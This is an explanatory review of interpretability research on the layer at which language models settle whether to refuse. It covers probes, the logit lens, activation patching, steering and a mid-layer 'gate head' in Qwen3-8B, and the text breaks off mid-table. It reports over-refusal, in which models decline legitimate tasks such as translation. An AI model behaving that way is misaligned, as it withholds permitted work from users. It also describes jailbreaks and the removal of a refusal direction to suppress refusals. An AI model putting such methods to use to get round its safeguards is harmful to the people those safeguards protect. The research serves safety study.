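# Do language models decide to refuse before their last layers have run? Evidence on early commitment in transformers

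## What it means for a model to decide at a given layer

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Almost all of these models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of processing steps called layers. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and to answer the rest. Researchers have tried to find out where in the stack a refusal takes shape. Early commitment is the claim that a model fixes its response at an intermediate layer, and that later layers carry it out without changing it.

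Early commitment would matter for safety in two ways. If the middle layers settle whether the model refuses, a monitor (a program that reads the model's internal activations) could flag the outcome before the model produces a word. But later layers could not repair a mistake, so the model would answer a disguised request that got past the middle layers, even if the later layers had enough information to recognise it. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) makes the strong claim that the model commits early, certain components carry the commitment forward, and no layer reverses it, even when it is wrong. Jacopin's evidence comes from rhymes and facts in two small models, so it doesn't establish whether the claim holds for refusal. It also leaves open what "commits" should mean, which is the harder problem.

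### From the prompt to the first word

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries each layer's output to all later layers. Whatever a layer writes there stays until another layer deletes it.

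Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the residual stream at another, always drawing on the same or earlier tokens. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the summed output of that layer's heads and m(ℓ) the output of its feed-forward block, then

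h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Any of these intermediate values can be called an activation. After the last layer, the model normalises (rescales) the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called its logit. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

A model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer token by token, feeding each new token back in (decoding). It computes the first token of its answer from the final state at the last position of the prompt, as the formulas in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) show. In a chat model, that position usually holds a control token, part of the formatting that marks the end of the user's message. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) treats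 this position as the site of the refusal decision. In four models, the activations there varied in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at positions inside the text. The control token has no content of its own, so any information about the request at that position must have come through attention heads.

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. In the two models that Jacopin studied, layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B both have a relative depth of 0.5.

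### Instruments that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. To study refusal, researchers record the activations of many prompts at some layer, label each prompt by whether the model went on to refuse, train the probe on some of the prompts and test it on the rest.

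High probe accuracy shows that a layer contains information correlated with refusal, but not that the model uses it. As *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) puts it, "A probe only shows that information is present." Even showing that requires a control, because a probe can fit accidental patterns in a vector with thousands of entries. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports that probes for politically sensitive content can reach 100% accuracy, but so can probes trained on shuffled labels. Their accuracy differed only when Frank tested them on a category of topics absent from training, where the probes trained on real labels kept 91% to 100% accuracy and the others fell to chance.

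The logit lens gives words in place of a yes or no. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, applying the final output step of GPT-2 to the residual stream at intermediate layers, and found that the predictions converged fairly steadily on the final answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the method in a form that makes clear what it leaves out. Let F(k) be everything that layer k adds, L the number of layers, N the normalisation and W the output matrix. Then

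output = N[h(ℓ) + F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L)] W

logit lens at layer ℓ = N[h(ℓ)] W

The logit lens reads a given layer's output as if the later layers added nothing to it. It therefore shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer, and these may differ from the words it favours after the last layer.

The logit lens can also fail outright. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. Early layers may store information in a format that does not fit the output matrix. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues propose instead, is much less biased. It adds a learned linear correction at each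 layer, trained to bring the lens's word probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This training complicates questions about commitment, because the tuned lens can learn what later layers usually add to a given kind of state. A tuned-lens reading of "refusal" at layer ten is therefore partly a prediction of what later layers will do.

Direct logit attribution breaks the final score into contributions from single components. For refusal, the general form is

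A(c) = N(x(c)) · [u(refuse) − u(answer)]

where x(c) is what component c adds to the residual stream at the last prompt token, u(refuse) is the average output vector of a set of refusal words, and u(answer) is the output vector of the word that would open a compliant answer. The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Frank keeps the scale of N fixed at its value for the whole residual stream, because the contributions would not add up if each had a scale of its own. A positive A(c) means that the component pushes directly towards refusal. Across the layers of Qwen3-8B, Frank found nearly the same profile of these contributions at the last prompt token as at the first generated one, so the push towards refusal is already there during prefill.

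*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains that direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. A head that works by activating other heads therefore gets almost no credit. For example, Frank's "gate head" in Qwen3-8B influences whether later refusal-related heads become active, but it accounts for less than 1% of the direct attribution. The method can also give a component too much credit. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a four-layer transformer in which later components erase what earlier ones wrote. The attribution still counts the erased contribution, although it never reaches the output.

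### Instruments that change activations

Researchers have to interfere with a piece of information to learn whether the model uses it. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and its activations are saved. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the matching one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. To study refusal, researchers use a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording.

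Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Putting an activation from the harmful run into the harmless run tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal, while the reverse swap tests whether the original activation was necessary for refusal. The results can differ. If refusal needs both signals A and B, inserting A alone into the harmless run does nothing, but removing A alone from the harmful run abolishes refusal. If either signal is enough, inserting A alone causes refusal, but removing A alone does not abolish it. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lay elsewhere. On Heimersheim and Nanda's account, this doesn't follow, because the patched activation may have been one of two relevant signals.

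Heimersheim and Nanda favour measuring a patch's effect by the logit difference, here a refusal score minus a compliance score, because contributions to the residual stream add up in it. But a patch that only damages the model can also change this difference, by making all words closer to equally likely.

A patching result describes the effect of one change in an otherwise normal run. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head whose patch moves the score by 0.5 would still move it by 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Patching one site at a time generally can't answer this, because it never tests both changes together. They tested these combinations on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to end a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". In the median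 run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory, and it may not hold for refusal.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run. The most common choice in this field is the refusal direction, usually computed as the average activation on refused prompts minus the average on answered ones. If adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, then the layers after that point respond to it. This doesn't show that they rely on it in ordinary use, because adding a large enough multiple of the direction can produce activations that no real prompt would.

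Ablation removes a component or a direction to test whether the outcome depends on it. Researchers may set a head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, or skip a whole layer. A changed outcome is evidence of dependence, though a crude ablation can damage many functions at once. An unchanged outcome is harder to interpret, because other heads can compensate and make an important head look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when the usual head is missing, and cite a measurement in which the compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

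### Four senses of "fixed"

Belrose and colleagues' equation splits the transformer into the layers up to ℓ and the layers after ℓ. The later layers receive only the state that the earlier layers produce, so the complete state at ℓ, meaning the residual stream at every position, determines the next-word probabilities. This is true at every layer, and even before the first, where the state is just the prompt. (Chance enters only afterwards, if the program draws a word at random from those probabilities.) So in one sense every first word is settled before the model has done any work. A claim of early commitment needs to be narrower than that, and the literature contains at least four narrower claims, often expressed with the same verb.

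Predictability means that a probe at layer ℓ correctly forecasts the model's response on new prompts. This is enough for monitoring, but it is weak evidence that the model has decided. Models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a probe that detects only harmfulness will forecast refusal quite well, even at a layer where the model has not yet used that information to choose whether to refuse.

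Lens visibility means that from layer ℓ onwards the lens favours the response the model finally gives. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) use "commits" in this sense in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, saw the tuned-lens probability of the correct letter rise steeply between layers 15 and 18, and described the model as committing to a letter there. For refusal, the result also depends on which token is used to represent it. Epifantsev and colleagues track the opening token of a typical refusal, such as "I", which can also open a helpful answer.

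Input independence means that after layer ℓ, changes to the representation of the request no longer alter the response. The test is to patch the request's tokens with activations from a harmless request. If the patch turns refusal into compliance at layer 5 but has no effect at layer 20, then by layer 20 the last position already contains all the information it will use from the request.

Late-layer independence means that changes to the layers above ℓ do not alter the response. This comes closest to early commitment as defined at the start, but the definition must specify which changes count. The last layer writes directly into the scores, so a large enough change there can alter any response. If refusals disappear when a late layer is skipped, it is also unclear whether that layer took part in the choice or only put an existing choice into words.

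Jacopin's irrevocability also requires that no later layer reverse the answer. Jacopin offers a more ordinary explanation for this stability and cannot rule it out. Residual streams may generally refine what is already strong in them and seldom reverse it, in which case a stable answer would need no special mechanism to protect it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a model has six layers and refuses if its score at the last prompt token ends above zero. The score is the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying. On prompt A, the six layers add 0, 0.3, 2.2, 0.5, −0.2 and 1.2. The running score is 0, 0.3, 2.5, 3.0, 2.8 and 4.0, so the model refuses. On prompt B, the score after layer four is also 3.0, but the last two layers add −1.5 and −2.5, so the score ends at −1.0 and the model complies.

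How can the same two layers, with the same weights, treat the same score so differently? The score is one number read off a state that contains thousands. Suppose that the last position also holds a quantity c, in a direction that has no bearing on the score, and that c is 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B. It might record that the request asks for a scene in a novel. Layer five adds −0.2 − 1.3c and layer six adds 1.2 − 3.7c. If s is the score after layer four, then

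final score = s + 1.0 − 5.0c

which gives 4.0 for A and −1.0 for B. Suppose also that both layers draw only on the last position. The four senses, applied after layer four, then give different verdicts:

| Sense | Prompt A (ends in refusal) | Prompt B (ends in compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Holds for a probe that reads both s and c | Holds for the same probe |
| Lens visibility | Holds: 3.0, then 2.8 and 4.0 | Fails: 3.0 and 1.5 favour refusal, and only the last layer shows −1.0 |
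| Input independence | Holds: nothing above reads the request's tokens | Holds, for the same reason |
| Late-layer independence | Holds against skipping: 4.2 without layer five, 2.8 without layer six | Fails: 0.5 without layer five, 1.5 without layer six, so the model refuses |

For prompt B, the request has had its full effect by layer four, and a good probe could predict compliance, yet the lens strongly indicates refusal. Someone using only the lens would report a commitment to refuse that the last two layers reversed, while someone using the probe and the patch would report an early commitment to comply, even though both had measured correctly.

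Prompt A's refusal is less secure than its column suggests. Skipping both late layers leaves its score at 3.0, but this only repeats the lens reading, which already leaves out all later layers. If prompt A received the late contributions from prompt B instead, its score would end at −1.0. Prompt A's refusal therefore survives the removal of the late layers, but late layers that push the other way can still reverse it.

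Suppose instead that c stays at the request's tokens until attention heads in layers five and six move it to the last position. Every score and lens reading is unchanged, so the lens cannot distinguish this model from the earlier one. But if the two prompts have the same state at the last position after layer four, no probe there can distinguish them, and input independence fails for both. Swapping the request's activations between the prompts at that layer makes prompt A end at −1.0 and prompt B at 4.0.

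### Why late patches look strong

One popular experiment copies the whole residual stream at the last prompt token of a refused request into the same place in the run of a harmless request, one layer at a time. The model tends to refuse a larger share of the harmless requests when the copy is made at a later layer. This increase does not necessarily show the decision forming.

Much of the curve's rise follows from how the experiment is constructed. Before the first layer, both prompts end in the same control token, so the patch exchanges identical vectors and has no effect. After the last layer, the output step uses only the patched vector, so the model must reproduce the first word of the refused run. The curve must therefore rise from no effect to full effect across the layers. At each later layer, the inserted vector contains more information from the harmful request, and fewer layers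 remain in which the last position can attend to the harmless one. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component patched at layer N already reflects unaltered versions of everything in the layers below. In their toy circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", patching one late neuron restores the answer without any patch to the earlier head that fed it. A model in which every layer contributed equally to the refusal would still produce a rising curve, even though no single layer settled the decision.

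Patching the request's tokens has the opposite bias. Before the first layer, replacing every token that differs amounts to running the other prompt, so the effect is complete. After the last layer, the effect is zero because the model no longer uses those positions to pick its first word. Input independence therefore always holds by the end of the stack, in every model. The informative measurements are the relative depth at which the effect disappears and how that depth compares with the depth for another model, or for another behaviour in the same model on the same prompts.

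## When refusal words and harm signals appear across the layers

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early layer-by-layer account of refusal, dividing the layers into three stages. In the early layers, activations already differ between harmful and ordinary requests. In the middle layers, the logit lens shows words with a positive or negative tone. In the late layers, these give way to the words that open an answer or a refusal. The models in the study are now old (Llama-2, Llama-3, Vicuna, Mistral and Falcon), but newer studies also find harm signals well before refusal words. It is much less clear which layer between the two determines the response, or whether any single layer does.

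### Harm is readable within a few layers

Zhou and colleagues took harmful requests from three published collections and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write ordinary ones. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers to tell the two apart from the activation at the last prompt position. Accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models, which have not yet had safety training, gave about the same results. They conclude that models learn to recognise harm during their initial training on text, and that safety training then attaches a response to it. The classifiers cannot have been detecting a decision to refuse, because the base models had not been trained to refuse.

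The classifiers may not have detected harmfulness either, because the harmful and ordinary requests came from different sources and could have been separated by topic or style. In the chat format every prompt ends in the same control token, so no classifier could do better than chance before the first layer. The chance-level accuracy there therefore does not show that the classifiers cannot overfit, though Zhou and colleagues treat it as proof.

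Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, had the same problem with Llama-3.1-8B. They compared refusals of harmful instructions with over-refusals, in which the model declines a legitimate task, such as translation, because the text is sensitive. A probe distinguished the two almost perfectly from layer 1. They warn that the probe may have picked up surface differences, because the two sets of texts came from different datasets.

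For part of an experiment in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used only harmful prompts, all from one collection, so the results don't depend on comparing harmful with ordinary text. They trained a linear readout to sort the prompts into ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from a category scores higher than one from outside it (0.5 is guessing). In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the average AUROC was already 0.903 at the first layer and rose only to 0.937 at the best one, layer 22. A control with shuffled labels scored 0.497. At the first layer, the last position has had only one chance to gather information from the request, so much of this early signal probably reflects vocabulary.

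### Toned words in the middle layers

In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers, words with an emotional tone appeared in the logit lens around layers 16 to 24. The base model showed no such words, and its middle layers favoured formatting words such as "answer" for both harmful and ordinary requests.

To measure how uniform the middle-layer words are, Zhou and colleagues defined Top-K Intermediate Consistency. For each of N prompts, they list the K tokens that the lens ranks highest at layer ℓ. They count the number of lists f(t) that contain each token t, and keep the set T of the K most frequent tokens. Then

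C(ℓ) = (1/K) × the sum of f(t)/N over the tokens in T

With K = 5, the value is 1 if every prompt has the same top five tokens, and 0.5 if the five most common tokens each appear in half of the top-five lists.

On harmful requests, the three Llama chat models had average consistency scores between 0.54 and 0.81 over eight middle layers. Jailbreaks, which are prompts reworked to get past a model's refusals, succeeded against them less than 5% of the time. Two Vicuna models averaged 0.25 and 0.36, and jailbreaks succeeded against them 65% and 48% of the time. Across all seven models compared, consistency correlated at −0.81 with jailbreak success and at −0.52 with the success of plain harmful requests. This is suggestive, but the sample is small, and much of the pattern is a contrast between the Llama family and the rest, which differ in many other ways. The measure also doesn't account for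 what the words mean, so a model whose middle layers favoured the same five formatting words for every prompt would score 1.

Zhou and colleagues based their main argument for a separate middle stage on jailbreaks. Within the first few layers, simple classifiers could still sort jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and ordinary requests into three classes, but the tone of the middle-layer words became ambiguous for jailbreaks. They concluded that the model still detects the harm and that the jailbreak disrupts the link from detection to response, the step this report calls routing. The classifier result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because jailbreak prompts have distinctive wording, and a classifier that puts them in their own class may be recognising that wording rather than the harm.

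Zhou and colleagues also imitated the disruption by replacing the last-position activation at layer 23 with one from a request about editing photos. The lens then showed affirmative words. But this patch, like other late patches at the last position, transfers far more than tone.

### Refusal as a direction, and harm as something else

Later work relies heavily on two findings. The first is that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, called the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed this direction for each chat model it studied. Removing it from the activations made models comply with many of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, nearly all of which they normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. When Maskey and colleagues repeated the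 removal test on Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. The model refused no harmless requests before or after the removal.

The removal test doesn't show at which layer the model decides to refuse. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at all layers and token positions at once, so the decision could happen at layer 10, at layer 25, or across the whole stack. Maskey and colleagues compared individual layers and found that refused and answered prompts lay furthest apart along the direction at layers 11 and 17 of 32. The two groups are easiest to separate at those layers, but the model may decide whether to refuse at others.

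Refusal seems to involve more than a single direction in a model's activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals and refusals of incomplete requests, and found a geometrically distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals, so the different directions seem to act on one shared control.

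*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to Epifantsev and colleagues, the paper separated the two representations by token position. If so, a curve that follows only the last prompt position can miss harm information held at other positions, and a late rise in that curve may partly reflect information arriving from another token.

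COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) gives causal support for the separation in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with 24 layers. It identifies internal features that are active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features abolished refusal, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength. The features are therefore necessary for refusal, but harm detection must combine with something else to produce it.

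In the same study, a probe distinguished harmful from benign content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but refusal consolidated only around layer 20 by one measure. COAI Research calls the 13 layers between them the "knowing-acting gap". Steering was most effective before refusal consolidated, at around layers 12 to 17, where it could both suppress and induce refusals. It worked less well in later layers and not at all in the final one, which reversed much of the accumulated safety signal as it prepared the output.

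The layer with the clearest signal may also be a poor place to intervene. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* compares three directions in the residual stream of the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The refusal direction separated its two groups of cases best, but its causal effects were brittle.

### When refusal words take the lead

Howard and colleagues saved 17 refusals of harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I", and applied the logit lens at the positions where the model produced particular words. At layer 18, "sorry" was not the top-ranked token in any of the 17. It first ranked top at layer 22, in 14 cases, and by layer 23 it ranked top in all of them. The word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", was less consistent, ranking top in 10 cases at layer 22 and in 15 after the final layer.

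The layer numbers from the lens show how late in the stack the model settles the next word of a refusal it has already begun, not the depth at which it decides to refuse. "Sorry" is the third token of the answer, so the model computes it after "I'm" is already in the text. This model began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests with the same four words, so after "I'm" the refusal was well under way. Howard and colleagues write that the readout "does not identify a causal refusal decision point".

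They also found that a linear readout at the last prompt token predicted whether a model would refuse when it always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 in seven models. Information that predicts refusal is therefore present before the model writes anything. But such a readout may draw on harmfulness, a choice already made, or preparation for the opening words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) documents such preparation in Qwen3-1.7B, for refusals due to missing knowledge. Nearly all of those refusals opened with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff, and the refusal direction mainly favoured the vocabulary of that phrase. The direction largely reflected the next few words, although it had looked like a signal of what the model knows about its own knowledge.

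The measured build-up also depends strongly on the form of the question. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B hazardous-knowledge questions with and without answer options. Without options, the tuned-lens probability of a refusal's opening token rose gradually, between layers 11 and 25 in Llama and between layers 16 and 35 in Qwen. With options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, the refusal token's probability stayed near zero at every layer. The probability of the correct letter rose steeply instead, between layers 15 and 18 in Llama, as already described, and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The instruction caused this change, since the options alone did not have the same effect. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding the instruction cut the probability of the refusal token from about 0.5 to 0.05.

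The opening token is a good marker of refusal in this experiment. Llama began 99.5% of its refusals with "I" but only 1.7% of its other answers. The comparison of the two curves is less reliable because Epifantsev and colleagues trained one tuned lens on open questions and another on multiple-choice questions, so the second lens had learned to predict letters.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that fast letter selection crowds out the slower build-up of refusal, but their measurements suggest that the multiple-choice format weakens the refusal signal before the lens shows any letter. At layer 11, before the letter begins to rise, Llama's activations on usually refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of about 0.12 in the open format, but only about 0.04 in the multiple-choice format. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two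 vectors point the same way.) Letter selection may, however, have already begun in a form that the lens could not detect.

To test whether the letter still depended on later layers, Epifantsev and colleagues ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the letter scores, which lie in roughly the last quarter of Llama's layers. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal token's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Heads well after layers 15 to 18 therefore still influenced the answer, though the correct letter remained far more likely than the refusal token. In Qwen, the ablation affected the letter less, and refusal did not return.

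### Late heads and over-refusal

Maskey and colleagues place the final decision later than any of these studies do. In their account of Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layers organise activations by task, and then many attention heads in the late layers jointly commit the model to refuse, with different heads involved for different tasks. They tested this by activation patching. They took one head's output at the last prompt position from a prompt the model answered and inserted it into the run of a prompt it refused.

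Patching individual attention heads changed few responses. Patching any one of the three strongest heads, two in layer 29 and one in layer 30, reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals. None of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues infer that many heads share the decision, so replacing one makes little difference. The result is equally consistent with other explanations: the relevant signal may already have been in the residual stream before the late heads ran, or the feed-forward blocks may have carried it. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the patching does not identify the responsible circuits.

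Steering at layer 30 alone cut over-refusals from 55% to under 18%, which is stronger evidence that late layers can still change the outcome. But a change so close to the output may have altered only the opening words. In gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, late steering had a weak effect. The two results come from different models and different kinds of refusal, so they do not contradict each other, but they do not identify a common depth at which refusal becomes hard to change.

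### What the order of the curves can show

Relative depth puts the main readouts on one scale:

| Model | Readout | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Toned words in the logit lens (Zhou and colleagues) | 16–24 of 32 | 0.50–0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Harm probe reaches 91% (COAI Research) | 7 of 24 | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Refusal consolidates (COAI Research) | 20 of 24 | 0.83 |
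| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal token rises, open questions (Epifantsev and colleagues) | 11–25 of 32 | 0.34–0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal token rises, open questions (Epifantsev and colleagues) | 16–35 of 36 | 0.44–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Sorry" takes the lead (Howard and colleagues) | 22–23 of 28 | 0.79–0.82 |

In every model where researchers measured both, harm information became readable at an earlier layer than refusal words did. This is good evidence that the information is available early, but weaker evidence that the model decides late, because the methods are biased toward finding this order. A probe can find information in whatever format a layer holds it, while the logit lens misses anything not yet in the output format.

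Two hypothetical 28-layer models could produce the same early harm curve and the same late jump in refusal words, even if they select refusal at very different layers. Suppose the first selects refusal at layer 5 and stores that selection in a direction unrelated to any output word until layer 22, while the second carries only harm information upwards until it selects refusal at layer 21. The gap between the curves would then cover layers that store the selection in the first model, but layers that come before the selection in the second.

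Prompts that are harmless but refused, or harmful but answered, could help distinguish the two models. If a probe at layer 10 can separate over-refused requests from equally sensitive ones that the model answers, it must be detecting more than harm. Maskey and colleagues ran a similar test. Their probe for over-refusal improved gradually and peaked in the middle layers, but the refused prompts may have contained more sensitive text than the answered ones.

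Even a probe or lens that predicted the response perfectly would not show that the response is fixed, because it reads a single, undisturbed run and does not test whether a later change would alter the outcome. Howard and colleagues give a clear example in their work on temperature, a setting that flattens the word probabilities before the program draws a word at random. At a temperature of 2, they drew ten answers to each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. The ten runs for each prompt had identical activations up to the first random draw, so the words drawn after every layer had run on the prompt could still turn a refusal into something else.

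## A mid-layer attention head that starts refusal in three models

The readouts described so far show where harm information and refusal words become visible, but they do not identify the components that connect the two. Greg Frank, chief scientist of the company Molt AI, looked for those components by changing single attention heads and measuring the effect on later ones. In each of three small models, he found one head near the middle of the network that he calls a gate head. He argues that it triggers later amplifier heads, which strengthen the signal towards refusal. The gate head's influence is measurable in all three models but much weaker than its name suggests.

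### Four models that recognise a topic and answer differently

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) starts from political censorship because models that recognise the same censored topic can respond to it in very different ways. Frank collected 24 questions on six topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and 24 matched questions on other subjects. For each model, Frank trained a probe to distinguish the two sets using five of the topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each topic had been the test. In four of the models, average accuracy was between 93.8% and 99.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. The same four models also answered sensitive questions in Chinese, and human reviewers sorted 32 answers from each model into categories that could overlap.

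| Model | Probe accuracy on unseen topics | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

Representing a topic as sensitive therefore does not by itself determine how a model responds. The response also depends on routing, which these models evidently learned differently. Another model, Yi-1.5-9B, detected political content but refused none of the English questions about it.

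The evidence for early detection is weaker than the accuracies suggest. Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results, and for Phi-4-mini this was layer 30 of 32. Accuracy averaged 83.3% for Phi-4-mini and 78.8% for GLM-4-9B across layers between 40% and 75% of the way through each model. Each test topic also had only two to eight questions.

Frank also removed the direction for political sensitivity from the activations of four models. This changed their behaviour most when done about 40% to 65% of the way through the layers, and less when done later. Frank took the decline to suggest that the response was already settled by then, but called the result an observation about a range of depths, "not a discovered internal schedule". That caution is justified, because a later removal leaves fewer layers for the change to affect, so its effect would tend to shrink even if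 nothing were settled early.

Removing the direction from Qwen3-8B stopped the model from refusing, but 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The direction evidently encoded knowledge of the topic as well as how to handle it. This matters for the main paper because Qwen3-8B is its central case.

### Four steps towards one head

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank gave Qwen3-8B pairs of questions that had the same form but differed in sensitivity. In one pair, the first question is about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the second is about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. Frank used 24 pairs to search for the gate and repeated the main tests with 120 pairs across 15 topics.

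Frank first used direct logit attribution to calculate how much each of the model's 1,152 heads (32 in each of 36 layers) pushed the output towards refusal words. Heads in layers 28 to 35 contributed most. Head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17) ranked only 292nd, and its rank stayed between 277 and 314 when Frank varied the refusal and answer words used in the calculation.

The second step was a directional intervention, which distorts part of a head's output during a run. If z is the output and q is a direction of length one associated with sensitive prompts, the new output is

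z′ = z − 5(z · q)q

Subtracting (z · q)q once would remove the sensitive part. Subtracting it five times reverses that part and makes it four times as large, so this is a stronger change than ablation.

To measure the effect, Frank had the model write a short answer y to the control question, then calculated how probable that answer was after different prompts:

ℓ(p) = the average of −log P(token) over the tokens of y, when they follow prompt p

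A lower value means a more probable answer. The value is normally higher after the sensitive question than after the control question, and an intervention on a head counts as effective if it lowers the value. L22.H7 had the largest effect and L17.H17 had the sixth largest. Layers 22 and 23 contained 13 of the 20 strongest heads.

The third step was activation patching, which Frank calls interchange. Frank took the ten strongest candidates from the second step and swapped each head's activations between the sensitive prompt s and the control prompt c, at every token position that the two prompts had in common. This gives two scores for a head h:

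necessity: N(h) = ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with h patched from c)

sufficiency: S(h) = ℓ(c, with h patched from s) − ℓ(c)

Frank reports necessity and sufficiency as percentages of the average gap ℓ(s) − ℓ(c). A candidate gate needs both, while a head with necessity but little sufficiency is a candidate amplifier, because it strengthens the sensitive response but cannot start it. L17.H17 had the highest combined score of the ten heads, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of about 0.3%. Frank then randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times, and the best of the ten heads never reached L17.H17's original score, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance.

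Attribution ranks L17.H17 so low because, unlike patching, it doesn't count the effects a head has through other heads. When Frank ranked only the heads up to layer 17 by how much they wrote along the direction of a probe for sensitive content, L17.H17 came second. But Frank never patched the other 1,142 heads in the model, and patching might have scored one of them higher.

In the last step, a knockout (a form of ablation), Frank set the output of L17.H17 to zero and recalculated the attribution of six later heads in layers 22 and 23. Five of them pushed 5% to 26% less towards refusal, and the sixth pushed about 10% more. In a smaller control test with 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing ten random heads from similar depths, one at a time, weakened them by 3.9% on average and by 7.7% at most.

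Attention patterns fit this account. On sensitive prompts, L17.H17 attended mainly to the token that made the question sensitive, while on controls with the same syntax it attended to punctuation. The amplifier heads attended to formatting and position tokens, which suggests that they respond to a signal already in the residual stream rather than detect the topic directly. Attention patterns only show which tokens a head reads from, not what information it extracts or how later heads use it.

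### The same search in two other models

Frank ran the full analysis on two more models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The gate again lay near the middle of the stack:

| Model | Gate head | Relative depth | Necessity | Later heads weakened by the knockout |
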